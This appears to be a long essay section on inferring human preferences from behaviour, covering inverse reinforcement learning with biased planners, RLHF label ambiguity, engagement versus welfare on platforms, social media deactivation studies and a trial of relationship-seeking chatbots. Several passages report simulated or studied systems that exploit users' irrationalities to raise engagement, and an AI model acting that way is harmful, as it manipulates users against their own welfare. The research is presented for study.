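If we assume the late-night user is noisily rational, her choices after eleven imply that continuing is worth about 3.7 points more to her than stopping. The table gives three accounts of her, with invented values for what she gains that night by staying up and what she loses the next day.

| Account | Pleasure tonight | Cost tomorrow | Net pull toward typing | Effect on her welfare |
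|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves chatting and chooses well | 6 | 2.3 | 6 − 2.3 = 3.7 | +3.7 |
| She is weak-willed and gives tomorrow a quarter of its proper weight | 6 | 9.2 | 6 − 9.2/4 = 3.7 | −3.2 |
| She reliably does what she dislikes | −1.4 | 2.3 | −(−1.4 − 2.3) = 3.7 | −3.7 |

All three explanations predict that she will write again about forty times for every time she stops. A thousand more nights of the same data would not help distinguish between them, but an assistant should keep the conversation going only if she loves chatting and chooses well.

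Watching her in other situations does not settle the question. If she sets a timer in the afternoon to close the laptop at eleven, she may be guarding against weakness of will. But she may also love chatting and set the timer because, in the afternoon, she overestimates how tired she will be, in which case the timer is the mistake. The theorem covers this evidence too, because her policy already includes what she does with timers. The timer favors weakness of will only if one assumes that she judges better in the afternoon than at night.

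### Writing the biases down

One response is to build particular biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a noisy but sensible choice may predict the smoking well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

Their planner allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so someone would rather take $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts for $3.23 and $110 in 31 days for $3.44, so the same person prefers to wait for the $110, then changes her mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

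Evans and colleagues simulated people who discount future rewards hyperbolically, walking around a small grid with restaurants on it. A naive walker sets off for a vegetarian cafe but gives in when passing a donut shop, while a sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. From the observed route, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise. In one test, the walker ate donuts two times out of three, but the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the vegetarian cafe. A program that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred from the same routes that the walker preferred donuts.

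When the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar routes, the participants rated temptation highest. But they had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice, and their agreement with the program does not prove that either is right. The program favors the cafe because it treats the walker's undiscounted utility as the real preference and the pull of a nearby donut as a distortion. Evans and colleagues built that distinction into the model before giving it any data.

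A system that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline, having underestimated how long the work would take. A system that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

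A bias can even help an observer infer a person's preferences if the observer models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two prizes she prefers, so the observer can't tell from her route which one that is. An optimist heads for the prize she prefers despite the risk of falling in, so the observer can infer her preference.

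*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots and proposes lowering β, the assumed reliability of a choice, for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely. Someone must first decide where bias is likely. Even then, a lower β only makes the late-night user's choices weaker evidence that she values chatting, and it can never turn them into evidence that she would rather sleep.

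### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody can list every bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, which they modeled with a neural network. They simulated demonstrators with different biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. They then inferred a reward function, planned optimally for it, and measured how much of the available true reward this plan collected.

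The method needed assumptions to get around the impossibility result. It assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this is not enough, because it is equally true of someone who reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants. One version therefore learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards, so it started with a planner trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent and adjusted the planner and rewards together.

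On average, the version with known rewards recovered 89.5% of the available reward, and the version with a rational starting point recovered 86.4%. With the same kind of network, assuming noisy rationality recovered 79.7% and assuming perfect rationality recovered 67.0%. But the learned planners were only approximate, which canceled much of the benefit. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the one learned from known rewards.

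Without the rational starting point, joint learning recovered only 2.6%, but it predicted behavior better. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, it predicted 72.4% of the actions on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the nearly worthless reward function.

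In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a network on examples of behavior paired with the true reward, so that it learns to predict the reward directly from behavior. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. It also learned from gestures, such as a simulated robot arm reaching toward the place where an object should go without picking the object up. A second robot trained on the reward inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% when trained on the true reward.

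The network could even infer the right spot from demonstrators who always reached for the wrong one, provided the wrong spot depended on the right one in a fixed way. With such training data, someone who reliably does what she dislikes is no harder to understand than anyone else. But the labels came from simulators in which the researchers had set the rewards. For the late-night user, somebody would have to label each evening with its true value to her, which requires the judgment the method was supposed to supply. Schwarzer and colleagues call extending the method to estimated rewards an important open problem. Their guarantee also requires people to behave the same way in use as in training, which they may stop doing once an assistant begins to change their habits.

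### A slightly wrong model of the person

If a developer settles for an approximately correct planner, the damage from a small error depends on which part of the planner is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a wrong noise level does no harm, because it only rescales the whole reward function. But they prove that the standard models offer no useful guarantee if the discount rate is even slightly wrong.

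Suppose a developer assumes that people value tomorrow's points at 99% of today's. The developer could add to one person's reward function a bonus of 990 points on the evening before each well-rested day and a penalty of 1,000 points on the day itself. At 99%, the two cancel, so the addition would not change her predicted behavior, and the developer cannot tell from the data whether it belongs there. If she really values tomorrow's points at 98%, the penalty counts for only 980 the evening before, and each rested day brings her a net gain of 10 points. If the bonus and penalty were a hundred times larger, the net gain would be 1,000. An ambiguity that is harmless when the assumed rate is correct can outweigh everything else in the reward function when that rate is off by one percentage point.

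Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes. In both cases, the learned reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that noisy rationality tolerates more kinds of error than perfect rationality does, but that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate. Small errors in the observed behavior can also reverse the inferred preference. Someone who picks an option 50.1% of the time acts almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but a noisily rational model assigns them opposite preferences.

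These are again worst cases, because they depend on allowing every conceivable reward function, including ones with enormous bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate point out that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is still included. A developer who allows only modest weights on sleep, fun and work would rule out the example above, but that limit would be an assumption rather than something observed.

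Some newer guarantees depend on assumptions about how people choose. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the environments in which an expert acts, and proves that the learned reward function carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own objective does. The proof assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behavior. An expert driver who slightly misjudges a junction may meet this condition, but a smoker who wishes to quit probably does not. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) shows that choices can generally reveal how similar an AI system's preferences are to those of the person it acts for, but it assumes that both follow the same simple formula for noisy choice.

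### Comparisons with hidden differences

The labels that train chatbots have the same problem. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models an annotator's choice between two replies as

log odds = default + attention × reward gap

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing one reply to the chance of choosing the other. The default covers habits such as favoring the left side of the screen. Attention measures how much of the real difference between the replies the annotator notices. If annotators split evenly, the replies may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that nobody noticed.

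Xing shows that any set of rewards fits any set of comparisons, given suitable defaults. If the observed log odds are 1, a skeptic who insists that the gap is −5 can set attention to 1 and the default to 6. A larger model or more labels of the same kind would not refute that claim. The skeptic's default has the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, since it accounts for whatever the proposed reward fails to explain.

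Uneven attention can mislead a developer even without a skeptic. In one of Xing's examples, replies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The flaws in C are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and A to C about 52.5% of the time each, and B to C about 62% of the time. The majority prefers the better reply in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first, with scores of about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C.

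Response times could help show how large a difference someone sees between two options. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An annotator who decides quickly may therefore see a clear difference, but she may also be bored, so a developer has to make an assumption about what speed means. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging advice, so the same pattern may not hold there.

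### Interventions and inner workings

A system could also change something and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who repeatedly choose among options and learn which ones work. Some users misperceive their results in a fixed way. If an option works half the time and a user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, she perceives a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time. Programs trained to tell the two users apart by their actions scored 50%, the same as guessing.

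Confirmation bias is different because the more a user trusts an option, the more readily she dismisses its failures. When Biechy and colleagues deliberately made options fail, unbiased users gave up on them and biased users kept choosing them, so 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the groups reliably. The same test cannot detect some fixed biases, such as a habit of overlooking successes, because a forced failure looks the same to users with and without the bias. The researchers think even 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive for real people, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test also works only because they had specified in advance how a biased user would behave.

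Another kind of evidence is how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her action is the same in both cases. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. But the observer would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents a goal and which represents a belief.

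### Systems that know people's weaknesses

A successful model of someone's biases is also a guide to exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that picks one video a day from 1,000 candidates for each of 150 users. Five features of a video matched or missed the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Five others, such as cliffhangers, matched or missed her irrationalities. The chance that she watched to the end was

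exp(−D² − E²)

where D is the distance between the video and her preferences, and E is its distance from her irrationalities. Her own benefit was 10 − 100D², so only preferences counted. Zero was the value of doing something else, which means that she gained from a video only if D² was below 0.1.

When a video service had complete information about its users and maximized completed views, they finished about 77% of the videos, but their benefit was about −2.4 points, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. Changing only the service's goal, so that it chose the video closest to their preferences, lowered the completion rate to 46% but raised the benefit to about +3 points.

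The initial harm done by the view-maximizing services depended on the information they started with. The service given only users' preferences did the least harm, because it could attract users only with videos they liked. The service given only users' irrationalities exploited these as fully as it could from the start and did the most harm. The service given neither fell in between. As they learned from what users watched, all three moved toward the −2.4 of the service given full information, so withholding information about irrationalities protected users only temporarily.

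The exact numbers mean little, because Gorman and Armstrong invented the formula and decided in advance which features counted as irrational. A viewer who enjoys cliffhangers might disagree with that decision. Still, the simulation gives a reason for caution about inferring biases before preferences, because a system that has inferred only the biases can influence people but can't identify what is good for them.

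### The economists' version

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin similarly conclude that choices alone never prove that someone has made a mistake, because a strange enough preference can explain any choice. They want economists to state which mistakes they think people make, and then use choices to infer mistakes and preferences together, rather than treat every choice as correct.

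A fair coin has landed heads four times in a row, and a gambler chooses a bet that pays $10 on tails over one that pays $11 on heads. If she wants money and doesn't care which side wins, she must think tails is more likely. That is a mistake, and the other bet would be better for her. But if she enjoys winning on tails, the same choice can be sensible. Most people would reject the second explanation, but only by relying on common sense, since her choice fits both. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an economist who assumes that she doesn't care which side wins is fixing part of the reward function, and can then infer the planner's error from her choice.

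Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more radical objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). When economists remove errors from people's choices to find their underlying preferences, they treat a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante and colleagues see no evidence that such an agent exists. They consider a man in a cafeteria who takes cake if it is at the front of the display and fruit if it is not. With unlimited attention, information and self-control, he would understand both options perfectly, but his choice might still depend on where the cake was, simply because he feels like cake when he sees it first.

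If they are right, the observer's problem is worse than a lack of data, because the man in the cafeteria may have no reward function to identify. Armstrong and Mindermann's setup gives each person one, although the observer cannot identify it. Someone could reply that the reward function only has to summarize what would be good for the man, and need not exist in his head. But then specifying it requires a theory of what is good for him, which fitting a model to his lunch choices will not supply.

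The objection from Infante and colleagues is weaker when a mistake concerns facts. Bernheim's Norma misremembered what was in the yellow box. To say she would have been better off with the apples, an observer needs only her ranking of three fruits, not a complete set of preferences for every occasion. The objection is stronger against attempts to recover someone's true tastes from choices that vary with mood and setting, even when she understands her options. The late-night user may be such a case, if she knows at midnight exactly how tired she will be.

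### Would a few shared assumptions be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the impossibility result also applies to people, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, will be enough to separate preferences from mistakes.

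Some evidence supports this hope. The joint method of Shah and colleagues obtained 2.6% of the available reward without the assumption that people are roughly rational, and 86.4% with it. The assumption is weak, and hardly anyone would dispute it for a person navigating a grid. Shared assumptions also settle many ordinary cases, such as the tourist who steps in front of a London bus.

But the researchers could check their results against the simulated demonstrators' true reward functions, which they cannot do for real people. The list of assumptions might also be long. Gorman and Armstrong give examples of what it would contain: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and does not enjoy it; moral values matter more than tastes; a person's unconscious prejudices should not count. The claim about anger is obvious, but the one about prejudices is a contestable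 view of which parts of a person deserve respect. Gorman and Armstrong think writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex, and they expect developers to add assumptions by trial and error.

People also tend to disagree where an assistant most needs them to agree. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which answer to a famous puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Nearly everyone assumes that people care somewhat less about the future, but that assumption doesn't specify a discount rate, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that a learner may need the exact rate.

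Common sense rules out only one of the three accounts of the late-night user. Almost everyone would reject the claim that she reliably does what she dislikes, so developers can safely build a preference learner that assumes she doesn't. The other two accounts both describe people most of us know. To choose between them, a developer has to decide how much a person's wish to keep talking at midnight should count against her wish the next week that she had slept, and people who agree about the tourist and the bus can disagree about how to weigh those wishes.

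## Separating temptation from lasting value in choice data

Someone who types until 1 a.m. and then wishes she had slept seems to want two incompatible things. Some economists and computer scientists model this conflict by giving a person two utilities. One measures how strongly an option attracts her when she chooses, and the other measures what the option is worth to her in the long run. A preference learner that estimated both could promote things of lasting value even when something else is more tempting.

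### Chips, salad and two systems

At a party, a guest finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips and wants more or hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without this doubt.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply this example to online platforms. They assume that the platform only wants to make its users better off, so nothing that goes wrong in their model comes from the pursuit of advertising revenue. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive system, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a reflective system, which thinks ahead. Four numbers describe her situation:

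- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is her outside option, the value of what she could otherwise do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, in which case she moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

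Each visit has two phases. While the reflective system is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that she would rather leave, but she stays for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive system. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

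The reflective system can foresee all this, so if the expected welfare is negative, she doesn't open the platform at all.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 3 and q is 0.8. She then wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
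| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would record steady improvement until the user abruptly stopped visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where a visit is worth nothing to the user, which in this example is at 15 items.

Sessions can also grow because the content really interests her for longer. If p were 0 and q rose to about 0.93, she would again see 14 items per visit, but her welfare would be 28 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length. The late-night user's record is ambiguous in the same way, since forty continuations for every stop could come from a high q, a high p or a mixture of both.

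### When more engagement means less welfare

Moreish content can also be more valuable, so some moreishness may benefit the user. Suppose that in the example v̄ equals 3 + p, so value rises with moreishness. As p increases, welfare rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, where p is about 0.55 and a session lasts about six items. Beyond that point, sessions keep growing to almost 20 items while welfare falls to zero. A platform that removed everything moreish would leave the user slightly worse off than one that stopped at the peak.

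Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content available is not the best for the user, it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds the reflective system's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos has the second problem if one short video would have taught the same thing. That problem can affect even a user with no impulses, so poor self-control is not the only reason engagement is a misleading measure of welfare.

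They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the most engaging content is nearly the best for the user. A platform with such content can safely treat long sessions as a sign that users are benefiting.

To find out which kind of content it has, a platform could look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions and fewer visitors suggest moreishness. The platform could also insert a suggested break, which should make little difference to users who are still interested but would let those who are only hooked leave. Or it could ask users how long they had meant to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from design changes depend on the designer's understanding of what a feature does, and cannot come from data alone. For example, someone who leaves at a break may have been hooked, or may have been enjoying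 the session until the break spoiled it.

### Choices and ratings as two measurements

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to estimate the two utilities from two kinds of data. Each item has a lasting value, which they call enrichment, and a temptation. Both influence what a person chooses and how she rates it afterwards, but with different weights:

choice score = a × value + (1 − a) × temptation

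feedback score = b × value + (1 − b) × temptation

She chooses the option with the highest choice score, and the higher an item's feedback score, the better she rates it. Anwar and colleagues assume that b is larger than a, because people usually think more carefully when rating something than when choosing it.

Suppose that a is 0.4 and b is 0.8, and that the user can choose between two items.

| | Value | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
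|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 2 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 |
| Item B | 4 | 9 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.0 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0 |

She chooses B, although she would give A the higher rating. A preference learner with the scores and the weights could calculate each item's value and temptation. With these weights, value is (3 × feedback score − choice score)/2, and temptation is 2 × choice score − feedback score. A has a value of (25.2 − 5.2)/2 = 10 and a temptation of 10.4 − 8.4 = 2, while B has a value of 4 and a temptation of 9. The learner could then recommend A, whereas one that used only choices would recommend B.

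Now suppose that lasting value has a weight of 0.6 in choices and only 0.2 in ratings, with temptation making up the rest. Let A have a value of 2 and a temptation of 10, and let B have a value of 9 and a temptation of 4. A's choice score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, and its feedback score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. B's scores are 7.0 and 5.0. The data are the same as before, but B now has more lasting value, so the user was right to choose it.

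The two accounts contain the same numbers with the labels "value" and "temptation" swapped, so no further choices or ratings could distinguish them. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. In this example, the ranking depends entirely on the assumption about reflection. Item A ranks as more valuable if the weight b is larger than a, and item B does if b is smaller.

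The assumption also does not determine the size of the difference. If ratings reflected only lasting value (b = 1), A would be worth 8.4 and B 5, a difference of 3.4 instead of 6. If a and b were equal, each item's two scores would be the same, and the learner could not separate value from temptation.

The assumption is plausible for films, because a viewer who rates a thriller the next day is no longer in suspense about how it will end. It is less plausible where people choose slowly and rate quickly. Someone might compare online courses for a week before enrolling in one, then give five stars to whichever lecture made her laugh. The late-night user rated each reply within seconds, in the same mood that kept her typing, so temptation may have influenced her ratings as much as her choices.

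### A test on film ratings

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million ratings of about 87,500 films by about 201,000 people. The collection doesn't record which films each person could choose from, so the researchers used the dates of the ratings to simulate what a recommender might have shown each person, and treated the film that person rated next as the one they chose. They also assumed that temptation has no effect on MovieLens ratings, which sets b to 1.

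From these data they estimated how tempting each film was and how much weight each person gave to temptation. They then treated the estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of film watching. Their recommender gave people more lasting value than recommenders based on clicks or ratings. The result suggests that the recommender works well if the model is correct. It does not show that ratings reveal lasting value, since the researchers assumed this.

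A more robust lesson from the paper is that recommending the most valuable item may do no good, because the person may not choose it. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of almost four hours, from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and only watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore have their recommender account for what the person would do instead. They prove that, if it has enough information about users and their alternatives, it should pick whichever item leads to the most expected value in the current round.

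Suppose the user's alternative is online gambling, with a value of −5 and a choice score of 6. If the recommender offers only item A from the first table, she gambles, because A's choice score is 5.2. If it offers item B, with a choice score of 7.0, she chooses B and gets a value of 4. B is the better recommendation even though A is worth more. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing. An extra suggestion can also do harm in this model, because a tempting item can draw the user away from a better one.

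### Giving up Facebook

To learn whether a product's appeal is mostly temptation, a developer can look at what happens when people stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks, then randomly assigned some of them to deactivate before the 2018 midterm elections.

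People who left Facebook for a four-week experiment spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that the payment users wanted for staying away fell by 14% afterward.

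That drop is hard to interpret. People may have discovered that they had overestimated how much Facebook did for them, in which case the lower price is closer to its real value. Or they may have lost the habit and developed other routines, in which case Facebook really was worth more to them before. Either way, a welfare estimate based on the original prices would describe people who were already regular users.

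A larger study before the 2020 election found small effects on how people felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compares people who stayed off a platform for six weeks with people who stayed off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Reason (2025), an American magazine, points out that the Instagram effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

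### Paying to be locked out

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, looked for a conflict between what people plan and what they do. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, describes the experiment further.

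To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Over the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than other participants.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits on their own use, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group did it, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. People who always did what they had planned would have no reason to pay for an app that locked them out.

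The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The figure was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. A system that treated every long session as a lapse would therefore misjudge many people.

People could overuse the apps this much and still be better off with them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, if 31 of every 100 items are unwanted, a visit is still worthwhile as long as 69 × (v̄ − W) is more than 31 × W, where v̄ is the average value of a wanted item and W is the value of the outside option. The average wanted item must then be worth more than about 1.45 times the outside option, which does not seem like much. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across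 American users, but they cite estimates that a single platform benefits its users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

The experiment probably overstates how many people would use such limits on their own, since the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use. The participants came from Facebook advertisements, so they did not represent the whole population. However, reweighting the data to match the population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

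The brief also distinguishes addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there, and engaging if they would choose in advance to have more of it. A developer could apply this to the late-night assistant by asking the user in the afternoon whether she wants that evening's replies to end with a question. If she says no but answers every question at midnight, the questions are addictive by this definition.

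### Wanting and liking

Psychologists also distinguish "wanting" something, which is the drive to seek it or continue with it, from "liking" it, which is the pleasure it gives. This distinction is central to a theory of addiction by the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. People usually want what they like, but they can also keep pursuing a drug or a gambling game that they enjoy less and less.

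In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues measured both temptation and lasting value in people who talked to an AI model. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. This one controlled how strongly the open model Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with the user, for example through humor, simulated emotion and claims to have had personal experiences. They prepared five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

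In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five versions and to either emotional or political topics. Only some participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a companion trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

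The study measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the model was, on scales from 0 to 100, after every conversation. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to about 4 points, because people tired somewhat of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first. Some of this change looks like the hedonic adaptation seen with songs and paintings. People found the two kinds of model about equally helpful throughout.

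As a measure of wanting, participants reported each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose faster over the month with those versions than with the others. Participants who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions also scored about 6 points higher on how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in the future. Most of these effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off.

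Kirk and colleagues found from individual trends that 23% of participants came to like the model less while feeling sadder at the end of each week. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. A month of conversations with relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations.

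These results are consistent with wanting separating from liking, but the evidence for wanting is indirect. Sadness at parting could also reflect affection, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The main classification also used only the direction of each person's trends, so a small fall in liking counted as much as a large one. Kirk and colleagues reply that attachment normally deepens along with a sense of being understood, and that this sense declined over the month. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, but overall, those with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so than those with relationship-avoiding ones.

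A preference learner could easily treat the difference between wanting and liking as the difference between temptation and lasting value. Wanting resembles temptation, since both can drive a choice that brings little benefit. But liking is how good something feels, and a pleasant thing may have no lasting value. The late-night user may have wanted and liked every reply. She regretted the tired days that followed, which neither measure covers. A system that measured enjoyment instead of clicks would correct for compulsive use that has stopped being fun, but it would still keep her up late.

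### What brain data could add

*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) sets out what brain measurements can and cannot contribute to separating the two utilities if behavior alone can't. One model it discusses takes a weighted average of long-run and short-run utility, with weights that depend on the situation. Suppose a cigarette has a long-run utility of −10 and a short-run utility of 8 for someone trying to quit. With a weight of 0.7 on the long run, the total is −7 + 2.4 = −4.6, and she doesn't smoke. If the smell of smoke lowers that weight to 0.2, the total is −2 + 6.4 = 4.4, and she does.

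Her choices also fit a rival account, in which her weights never change and she enjoys cigarettes more in smoky rooms. Brain measurements could distinguish the two accounts if the accounts predicted different signals and researchers had good evidence that each signal measured what they took it to measure. Such data could also help identify the moments when a cue starts to affect someone, which people describe poorly afterwards.

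However, Zhu argues that no data can determine the standard of welfare. Suppose researchers scanned the user who chose between items A and B. They might find one signal with strength 10 for A and 4 for B, and another with strength 2 for A and 9 for B. This would be good evidence that her choices have two ingredients, but someone would still have to decide which one to call lasting value. If one signal faded within minutes, "temptation" would be a natural name for it, but whether a desire should count for less because it is brief is a value judgment that a scan can't settle.

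Brain data may also be unnecessary. Zhu notes that the United Kingdom passed its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 without relying on any. Surveys and choices had already shown that most smokers say they want to stop.

### Is the long-run self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective system's preferences are the user's actual ones. Their model gives no weight to the impulsive system's pleasures. When p was 0.8 in the table, the user saw four unwanted items, each counted as a loss of 1. If each item had also given her pleasure worth 1, and the platform counted it, the loss would disappear.

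Anwar and colleagues argue that their recommender is not paternalistic, since it imposes no outside moral standard and only decides which of the user's two selves to serve. They suggest that a platform could let people choose at the start between their system and one that maximizes engagement, and they predict that people would always choose theirs. But this prediction depends on asking at the start, when the reflective self answers. Someone asked at midnight, halfway through a series, might well choose the system that maximizes engagement.

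There are better reasons to favor the long-run self. It can consider both tonight and tomorrow, while an impulse responds only to what is on the screen. The phone experiment also suggests that people are serious about their plans to cut down, since they spent money on them. But payment alone cannot show which self is right. Someone may also pay for a year's subscription at midnight, and that would not prove that her midnight self knows best.

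The benefits of following the plan were also modest. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group that was paid to cut down, about the same as after four weeks without Facebook. It rose by 0.04 in the group with limits, which could have been chance. Neither group became significantly happier or more satisfied with life. The estimated loss from self-control problems was only $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per hour at 48 minutes of overuse a day. Three weeks may be too short for larger benefits to appear, but these results give little support to the idea that following long-run plans saves people from serious harm.

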